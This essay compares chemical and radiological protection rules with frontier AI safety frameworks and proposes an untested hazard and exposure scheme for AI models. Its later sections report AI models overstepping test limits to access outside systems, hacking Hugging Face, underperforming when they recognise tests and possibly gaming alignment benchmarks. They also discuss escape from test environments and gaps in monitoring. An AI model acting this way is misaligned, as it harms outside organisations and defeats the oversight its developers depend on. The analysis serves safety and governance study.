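Suppose two measures each let through a tenth of a contaminant when they work and all of it when they fail, and each works only 90% of the time. Each alone lets through an average of 0.19 of the contaminant. If their failures are independent, the two together let through 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036, a 28-fold reduction. If they always fail at the same time, they let through 0.01 for nine tenths of the shift and everything for the remaining tenth. That averages 0.109, only a 9.2-fold reduction, even though each measure still works 90% of the time.

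Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables two protections. A power cut can stop both an extraction fan and the compressor that supplies air to a worker's hood. An untrained night shift may leave the exhaust off and the masks in the cupboard. A cut to the maintenance budget may affect both fans and filters. If the poison is slow and has no smell, workers can't sense that both protections have failed.

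Designers can reduce this overlap by giving the two measures different power supplies, different inspectors and different ways of working. A battery-powered respirator would survive a power cut that stopped the fan. An alarm on the exhaust duct would alert workers when they most need their respirators, and could make the respirators a true backup for the fan.

Two measures can also give less protection together than multiplying their separate reductions would predict, even when both work properly. Suppose half the particles in a dust can never pass a certain type of filter, and a fifth of the other half do. One filter lets through 10% of the dust, a tenfold reduction. A second identical filter receives only particles that can pass, and lets through a fifth of them. The pair therefore lets through 2% of the dust, which is a 50-fold reduction instead of the predicted hundredfold.

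### Radioactive sources in the field

Security regulators face the same choice when a radioactive source leaves its building. A radiography crew checking pipeline welds cannot bring a vault, a fence and an alarm system, so the American security rule for Category 1 and 2 sources, 10 CFR Part 37, lets surveillance by the crew replace some physical barriers. A portable device needs two independent physical controls, such as a locked case chained inside a locked truck, only when it is not "under direct control and constant surveillance".

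If the device is in or on a vehicle, the crew must also disable the vehicle when nobody is watching it, unless safety rules at the site forbid this. Taking out the ignition key does not count. Like the exception for respirators, the exception for surveillance applies where the engineered measure would make the work impossible, and it ends when the work ends.

Surveillance by the crew can substitute well for an alarm sensor, but it is a poor substitute for physical barriers. A crew member who sees a stranger pick up the device detects the theft at once, and no one has to assess an alarm. But the crew has no barriers to delay the thief until the police arrive. It has little more than its own presence, a quick call and perhaps a tracking device that helps police recover the source afterwards.

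These safeguards can also fail together from a common cause. The people watching the device usually also hold the keys to the case and the truck, so a thief who threatens or bribes them defeats surveillance and both locks. A second crew member helps if one is tired or distracted, but helps less if a gang confronts both. Industrial radiography's accident record is another reason to return a source to a locked store when the job is finished.

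### American proposals on respirators

Respirators are at the lower end of the hierarchy of controls. In July 2025, OSHA proposed revising the respirator provisions in its standards for asbestos, benzene, lead and other substances. According to Jenner & Block's *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency's Respirator Standard Overhaul* (2026), the agency argued that relying on its general respirator standard would remove duplicate duties without reducing protection.

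One proposed change would leave the question of when employers must use respirators to the general standard. AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026) reports that OSHA's construction advisory committee supported this for nine substances, including benzene, lead and asbestos, and opposed the proposed changes for four others, including vinyl chloride. The general standard would still put engineering controls before respirators. But it is less specific than the benzene list, so employers and inspectors might have to argue about whether a breakdown or an occasional repair makes engineering controls infeasible.

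The committee also wanted to keep the high-efficiency filter requirement in five of the standards, and could not agree on the proposals about protection factors and training. *OSHA Announces Public Hearings this Summer for Over 20 Proposed Rules* (Watson, Vassalo and colleagues, 2026) gives 19 August as the start of the hearings.

A separate proposal would end compulsory medical evaluations for workers who wear disposable filtering masks or loose-fitting powered respirators, which OSHA considers less of a strain on the body than other types. OSHA's advisory committee voted five to four against the change, according to the agency's notice reopening the comment period in June 2026. *Lawmakers Urge OSHA to Reconsider Respiratory Protection Changes* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that 27 Democratic lawmakers asked the agency on 29 October to withdraw the respirator proposals because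 they were concerned about workers with existing medical conditions. A worker who finds it hard to breathe through a mask is also likely to take it off, and the effective protection factor falls quickly as wearing time decreases.

The dispute over mines bears more directly on the central question of whether respirators should count towards an exposure limit. In 2024 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) lowered the limit for silica, a rock dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer, from 100 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. According to the law firm Ogletree, the proposed rule would have accepted respirators only temporarily and as a supplement to other controls, and would not have accepted job rotation at all. E&E News' *White House completes review of black lung dust rule* reports that an industry association objected that companies could not count respirators towards compliance.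 A federal appeals court suspended the rule's compliance deadlines in April 2025, and MSHA has continued to enforce its older standards.

On 10 November 2026, MSHA proposed a revision to its 2024 silica dust rule for mines. The revision keeps the limit of 50 micrograms and draws on OSHA's standards for respiratory protection, according to *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA and a critic of the plan, writes in *MSHA Silica Proposal* (2026) that a 21% allowance for measurement error would let exposure reach about 60 micrograms before a mine was in violation. The proposal would also let operators put miners in respirators depending on the results of air sampling.

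Suppose the air beside a rock-cutting machine contains 400 micrograms of silica per cubic metre. If a half mask were credited with its assigned protection factor of 10, the miner's calculated exposure would be 40 micrograms, within the limit. But if the miner wore the mask for only 90% of the shift, the actual average would be 76. The case for accepting respirators is strongest where ventilation and water sprays cannot reduce the dust further and the alternative is to stop cutting. It is weaker where the operator could still improve the sprays, because masks are cheaper and the calculation does not show the difference in protection.

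Allowing more use of respirators would also make checks more important. HSE suggests checking every week that people follow working methods. Barab reports that under the proposal, only samples taken by MSHA inspectors could lead to a citation for exceeding the limit, and that inspectors generally visit a mine two or four times a year. Mine operators could still check every week themselves.

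## Hazard and safeguard scales in current AI frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, write their own rules for grading dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards. In AI, safeguards are measures to prevent misuse, theft or loss of control, whereas in nuclear law the word refers to accounting and inspection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve company policies and finds that they share a structure in which capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, trigger stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy) from theft, and others limit what users can do with the model.

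An AI company needs both a filter that blocks dangerous requests and security for its model weights, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter. The filter is comparable to a laboratory's fume hood, and weight security to its vault.

### What the developers grade

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to grading hazard the way chemical regulators do. It commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations.

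OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can on its own discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. The grade describes what the model could do with those tools, even if a particular user never gets them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

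Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds. Its table gives two sets of measures for each, one that the company plans to take itself and one that it recommends for the whole industry:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
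| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| People rely heavily on the model, and it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Report on its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out such sabotage |
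| The model can replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or automation dramatically speeds up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and test the model's behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model itself |

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include programs that screen for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the screening, continual testing for ways around the restrictions, and security controls.

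For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a dangerous model would seem less dangerous as soon as similar ones became common. Competitors' models can still affect the decision to proceed. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from competitors' models, its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

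### From a threshold to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) links hazard levels to safeguards by setting when the safeguards must be in place. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI judges what is sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

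In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising this framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy paired capability levels with required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them in time. Anthropic at first used the term for both models and safeguards, then restricted it to safeguards in 2024. Since February 2026 it has used the levels only to describe protections already in place.

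For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This resembles the performance-based rules of nuclear security. For novel weapons, Anthropic expects that making this argument will require roughly "SL4" security, the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined by the strength of the attackers each level should stop.

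For automated research, the attackers that security must withstand also depend on politics. Anthropic would require security against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. An international agreement could therefore lower the required level of security even if the models stayed the same.

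Anthropic's separation of its own plans from its recommendations for the industry weakens the link between hazard and control. A model that can help design novel weapons is more dangerous than one that helps with known types, but Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. It recommends a higher standard for the industry without promising to meet it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

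Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as strong. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but noted that the company could always revise its policy.

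A 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposes that a developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, then choose pairs of measurements. In each pair, a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, tracks the danger, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold. If a model crosses the risk threshold, the developer may proceed only if the safeguards meet the control threshold.

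Suppose a developer decides that a model that completes at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks needs filters that stop 99% of attempts at misuse. If the model completes 65% and the filters stop 95%, the developer has to improve the filters before going ahead. Measuring how well the filters work addresses a weakness of COSHH Essentials, which assigns a hood a tenfold reduction in exposure whether or not anyone has tested it. But the two thresholds are sound only if the reasoning that connects them to the tolerable risk is sound, and a filter that stops 99% of a tester's attempts may stop fewer of a skilled attacker's.

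### Where exposure enters

In control banding, the user estimates exposure separately from hazard. For an AI model, the closest equivalents to exposure are who can use it, what it can access, how independently it acts and how widely it is used. The frameworks account for these factors in different places.

Anthropic includes some conditions of use in the threshold itself. Its column heading is "Capability or usage threshold", and the sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on the model and what it can access. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it once a company lets it help train its successor. This makes sense for sabotage, since a model with no access to anything important has little to sabotage. But restricting access can then lower the hazard grade as well as the risk, so a reader cannot tell from the grade alone whether the model is harmless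 or would be dangerous with more access.

OpenAI uses exposure to choose safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges them by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The stage works rather like an exposure band, and a model can keep the same capability grade throughout.

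China's framework includes exposure in a combined risk grade. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matching countermeasures to the grade. An appendix covers the grading principles. Of the three criteria, level of intelligence is closest to hazard, while scenario and scale mostly describe exposure. The risk from an unchanged model can therefore rise when a hospital adopts it or when millions more people start using it.

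The Chinese approach can account for widespread use of a moderately capable model, which a threshold based only on ability would miss. But two regulators who disagree about a grade must first work out whether they disagree about the model or its use. The committee also divides its safety guidelines among four activities: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. This division helps because a hospital, for example, can control who uses a system but cannot retrain the underlying model.

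Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case of exposure. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current regulation. Filters that users can delete should not lower such a model's hazard grade.

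### Proposals for a common hazard scale

Each developer sets its own thresholds, so OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold are not on a shared scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy document that names no author, proposes that the US government create a shared scale. The standards institute NIST, the DOE's laboratories, and defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with an implementation plan.

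Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, but would oversee only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

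The proposal cites two precedents: the DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels. Both show that a government can require stronger protection for more dangerous work. The biosafety precedent is less straightforward, because the CDC's handbook relies on a risk assessment of the particular protocol, and WHO has abandoned numbered levels. The AI proposal has no separate step for assessing exposure, so if agencies applied it literally, a model in an isolated laboratory would need the same safeguards as the same model with internet access.

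The six-month deadline is also ambitious. The IAEA took about twelve years to revise its transport limits, even though it already had a method and established units.

Other politicians also want binding rules. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes the American senator's plan, which includes mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. In Britain, the parliamentary committee's list of gaps begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

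### Whether governments should fix the levels now

The main argument for government-set levels is that a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether the model is too dangerous. According to the American framework, without agreed standards, regulators have nothing to require, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have less guidance when deciding who is liable. Common levels would also let outsiders compare companies.

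Anthropic supports part of this argument. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence.

The argument against fixing levels now is that nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities well enough. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI policy proposal, that agreed evaluation methods do not yet exist. Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The Chinese committee cites reports of models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, which could place them in too low a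 grade.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a definition can be hard to apply even for the company that wrote it. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with even greater acceleration likely. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

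Suppose the annual gain would have fallen to 3 without AI, but AI tools keep it constant at 9. The tools have more than doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this does not cross the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

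This test also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. It measures the pace of a whole field or company as well as a particular model's ability. By contrast, two inspectors who know a cobalt source's activity will calculate the same A/D ratio.

Uncertain measurement is a good reason to keep precise test scores out of law, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to developers, who already have to decide whether their models have crossed these thresholds. Other regulators have also set boundaries before they could justify them precisely. The IAEA based two of its boundaries for radioactive sources partly on professional judgement, though it at least had an agreed unit for measuring the sources.

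Some organisations favour starting with working practices. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a plan to develop best practice with industry. This could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments establish safeguards that already have consensus and strengthen them as capabilities change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, but doubts that they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear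 power.

Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and three of the revisions changed how it defined or applied a capability threshold. Few legislatures could correct a flawed threshold that quickly. But a company that can change its own threshold in a few weeks can also do so when a model is about to cross it, and an outside body would make that harder.

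## Building a two-axis scheme for AI

A few short tables are enough to grade an AI model's hazard and exposure separately and look up the safeguards it needs. The scheme below is only an illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. Its bands, its cut-offs and its rule for combining the two grades are inferred from chemical, radiological and nuclear practice, and nobody has tested them.

### The scheme

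Testers first grade the model's hazard in three domains. They remove its filters and give it the best tools and prompts that an attacker could plausibly find:

| Hazard band | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Explains known attacks | Explains textbook biology | Needs a person to guide each step |
| H2 | Speeds up a skilled attacker | Speeds up a trained scientist | Works alone for hours and may break rules to finish a task |
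| H3 | Breaks into well-defended systems alone | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Can hide its actions from routine monitoring |
| H4 | Could disable many essential services at once | Can replace the experts needed for a novel weapon | Could escape the developer's control and keep running elsewhere |

They then grade exposure. The highest entry in any column sets the band, so a model that three testers use with an open internet connection is in X3:

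| Exposure band | Who has access | Outside connections | Copies running at once | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Named testers | None | Up to 100 | Held by the developer |
| X2 | Staff and vetted customers | Approved systems | Up to 10,000 | Held by the developer |
| X3 | Anyone with an account | The open internet | Over 10,000 | Held by the developer |
| X4 | Anyone | Whatever users attach | No limit | Published |

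Each safeguard level names the adversary it has to stop:

| Level | Adversary | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A careless or curious user | Usage rules, logs and a basic filter |
| 2 | A determined individual, or a model that breaks rules to finish its task | Tested filters, guarded weights, and network blocks that the model cannot change |
| 3 | An organised group with one insider, or a model that deliberately hides its actions | Level 2, plus live monitoring, two-person control of the weights and an independent backup for each barrier |

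The joining rule gives a result for each domain, and the developer follows the strictest:

| Hazard band | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| H2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Review |
| H3, cyberattacks or weapons | 2 | 3 | Review | No release |
| H3, loss of control | 3 | 3 | Review | No release |
| H4 | Review | Review | Review | No release |

"Review" means independent experts decide the case. H3 has two rows because limiting access to a few testers keeps criminals away from a model but does not restrict what the model itself might do.

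### One model in three settings

Suppose a model is in H3 for cyberattacks and H2 for the other two domains. During internal testing, ten researchers run 50 copies with no outside connection, which is X1. The required control level is 2 in all three domains.

The developer then offers the model to 200 vetted security companies, which may connect it to systems they have permission to test. This is X2. The cyberattack grade now requires level 3, so the developer has to add live monitoring and two-person control of the weights before the first customer logs in. The hazard grades stay the same because the model has not changed.

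Publishing the weights would put the model in X4, and the rule forbids that because of the cyberattack grade. Adding safeguards cannot change the result, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer would have to reduce the hazard instead, as a garage does when it switches to a safer solvent. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from a model's training. The model did worse on a hacking test, but still far better than its predecessor. Under the scheme, a lower score helps only if it moves the model into a lower band. Users with enough data and computing power might also train the missing knowledge back in.

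A regulator can recall a faulty batch of drums or search for a lost radioactive source, but nobody can recall published model weights, because every copy is complete and anyone who has one can make more.

Supporters of open release can reply that withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already public. That is a fair argument about the added risk of one more release, and reviewers could consider it for a model in H2. It does not lower the model's hazard band, because the model is just as dangerous whether or not a similar one is public.

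### Grading hazard without a unit

A cobalt source weakens on a known schedule, and no new tool makes it stronger. An unchanged AI model can become more dangerous when someone writes better software for connecting it to hacking tools, or finds a prompt that draws out an ability the testers missed. A developer that keeps the weights private can regrade the model every few months and tighten the safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can't tighten safeguards on the copies other people have downloaded.

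Tests can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several possible reasons, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz writes that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the hidden abilities were strong. One wrong assumption could therefore undermine several parts of the safety argument at once, just as a power cut can stop both a fan and an air supply.

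Grades for loss of control are the least certain. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

Qualified people can read the same evidence differently. In its August report, Anthropic put its models below the threshold for dangerously fast automated research, though with reduced confidence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning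 threshold.

One response is to assign a model the higher band whenever tests cannot rule it out, as the transport rules do for unknown contents. This gives developers a reason to test well, but if nobody can rule out H4 for any leading model, they all go to review and the bands no longer distinguish between them.

The missing unit causes a deeper problem in the joining rule. HSE could divide a predicted 500 ppm by a hundred and compare the result with a target. An AI scheme cannot do this because nobody knows how many times more harm an H3 model could do than an H2 model, or by what factor level 3 safeguards reduce that harm. The scheme can still reasonably require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but the ranking alone cannot show that any level of safeguards is strong enough.

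### Hazards with no known limit

The scheme sends every H4 model to experts because nobody can name an acceptable level of exposure to compare with the predicted level. For example, nobody can defend a target for how many times a filter may let a model help someone design a novel pathogen. COSHH Essentials sends every group E chemical to experts for the same reason.

Experts on AI have less to work with than a hygienist called to a factory, who has instruments and records of past exposures. OpenAI says it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The review could therefore take a long time, and the developer needs a rule for the meantime. A cautious rule would keep the model in X1 at level 3 until the reviewers finish, and treat the absence of a decision as a refusal.

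Grading each domain separately makes the referral more useful. If a model is in H4 for biological weapons and H2 for cyberattacks, the reviewers know where to begin. But separate grades can hide interactions between domains. A model that is good at hacking is also better able to escape its developer's control, so reviewers should see all three grades together.

### Barriers that wear off

High running costs can protect against misuse for a while, as radiation protects used nuclear fuel. Suppose an attack with a certain model takes $100,000 of computing, and the developer argues that individuals cannot afford it. If the price of the same computation falls tenfold each year, the attack will cost $10,000 after one year. A regulator that considers this affordable for an individual should end the credit then.

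Computing prices do not fall as predictably as caesium decays, so the credit needs a fixed expiry date and a clause that ends it sooner if prices fall faster than expected. It should not apply when the threat is a government or a rich criminal group. It should never count towards a decision to publish the weights, because the developer could not add safeguards to published weights once the cost had fallen. These rules are inferences from the treatment of used fuel, and no AI incident has tested them.

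Limited ability is another barrier that weakens as models improve. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed for METR that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. In the scheme, that is a finding about the hazard band. It provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would contain a stronger model, so it should expire when the developer trains one.

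That can happen within months. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed a very low risk of automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because a missing answer in a small staff survey had been counted as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because other evidence indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do such research in key domains. By mid-July, Anthropic had the models that METR thought might have crossed the early warning threshold, including an unreleased one that staff used heavily.

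### The model as an adversary

A nuclear site's design basis threat describes human adversaries. Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed that an AI developer also has to plan for threats from the model itself.

In one test, the British government's AI Security Institute asked the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

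In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The cause is disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The British test supports the second account because its internet connection was intentional.

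A network block has to work whether a model is hostile or reckless. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's threat model for focusing on intentional harm. He cites the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and caused what he saw as mostly incidental damage. The scheme therefore puts a reckless model at level 2 and a deceptive one at level 3.

The comparison with nuclear security is weaker here. Purer plutonium is more dangerous, but it does not make the thief stronger. A more capable model can be a greater hazard, a more attractive target for thieves and a stronger adversary at the same time. A developer that raises a model's hazard band should therefore also reconsider which adversaries its barriers can stop.

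### Test environments with a stated limit

A certificate for a transport package lists the contents the package may hold. An AI test environment could have a similar certificate that names the highest cyberattack band it can contain, the tools it allows and the software versions that inspectors checked. Any change to the configuration would suspend the certificate until someone repeated the checks. The model in the earlier example would need an environment certified for H3.

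The four Anthropic incidents are strong evidence for such checks. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The tests should have been in X1, but an internet connection put them in X3, where an H3 model needs expert review. An automatic attempt to reach an outside website before each run would probably have exposed the fault.

A capable model may find a way out of a correctly configured environment, so checking the connection is not enough. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

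Package tests are easier to trust than tests of an AI model's environment, because the laws of physics do not change after the test. An environment that withstands an H2 model's attempts to escape may fail against an H3 model that finds an unknown flaw. Inspectors could attack the environment with the strongest available model, but the result would not show whether the environment could contain a stronger one. A developer could run the newest models on computers with no physical network connection, but would then be unable to test them on some realistic tasks.

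Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than good design. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases based on the developer finding no problems at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the evidence. An environment's certificate should therefore cover how its builders designed the barriers and who may alter them, as well as the test results.

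### Adding up copies and outputs

Anthropic found the first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000. The British institute recorded unsanctioned actions in about one run in five, a rate almost ten thousand times higher. But Anthropic counted unauthorized access to outside systems across several models, while the institute counted any harmful departure from the test by one model. Neither rate could safely be multiplied by the number of copies in another setting to estimate incidents there.

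Even when the rate per run is known, small numbers of copies can matter. If the institute's rate held and runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would be

1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Copies of a model share the same weights and may share the same flaw, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Agents working together might also do things that none could do alone. The sum of fractions used for radioactive sources has no term for either effect, and nobody has a threshold for AI to divide by. The scheme therefore counts copies only in broad bands.

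Theft differs even more from the nuclear case because, unlike plutonium, stolen model weights can be copied, and the thief can run as many copies as their computers allow. A small-quantity exemption therefore makes no sense for weights, although it may make sense for a limited number of supervised agents.

A user can also split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless. Adding up the answers is an unreliable way to measure the danger, because ten versions of the same fact help the user no more than one, while a single missing step may help more than everything before it. A developer could instead list the steps such a project requires and track how many the user has received help with. If a project had eight essential steps, help with four might trigger a review, even if every answer had passed the filter.

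One inference from the IAEA's barrier test is that an AI scheme should count across all the accounts one person can reach. This rule is hard to apply because a careful attacker can open accounts under several names or divide the work among different companies' models. Regulators have no running total of small radioactive sources, but they can at least trace the licences. Tracking users across AI companies would require much more intrusive records, so such a rule probably belongs only in the highest-hazard domains.

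### Where procedures may not replace containment

For H3 and H4 models, instructions and background checks should supplement technical barriers, not replace them. An instruction that describes a test as isolated does not isolate it. Vetting can also fail, as happened with Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record that would have alerted it. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the attackers at Anthropic's lower threshold for such weapons.

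The arithmetic for respirators understates the risk from a gap like this. Suppose a filter cuts dangerous answers a hundredfold but covers only 98% of traffic. The fraction that gets through is 0.98/100 + 0.02, or about 0.03, which is still a 34-fold reduction on average. But an attacker, unlike dust, can search for the uncovered 2% and face no filter there, so the weakest route matters more than the average.

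Some legitimate work is impossible with filters on. Testers need to see what a model can do without them, and security researchers may need to study real attacks. For a similar reason, US rules allow a radiography crew to replace some physical barriers with constant surveillance. An AI developer could likewise allow work without filters if the model stays in a certified environment, logging stays on and the exception ends with the task.

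### Comparing predicted and actual performance

COSHH Essentials relies on assumed reductions in exposure. An AI scheme could instead record three measurements for each safeguard: the share of traffic it covers, the share of planted dangerous requests it stops, and the time it takes to discover a failure. A filter that stops most planted requests can still cover little of the traffic and fail for a long time before anyone notices.

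Anthropic's eleven-month gap was a failure of coverage. The company later used another model to search every message people sent during that period. Constantin reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These figures are somewhat reassuring about the gap's consequences, but they depend on the model having detected dangerous requests.

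A search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did with the cybersecurity tests. Its first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included an incident from January 2026, which became known in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. Anthropic found no other case of similar or greater severity.

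Mowshowitz takes the original delay as a reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a model misbehaving. The delay does show that routine monitoring was not enough for those tests. The wider search is better evidence, but it came after the damage. For an irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, the alarm must leave enough time to respond, as it must for a vault.

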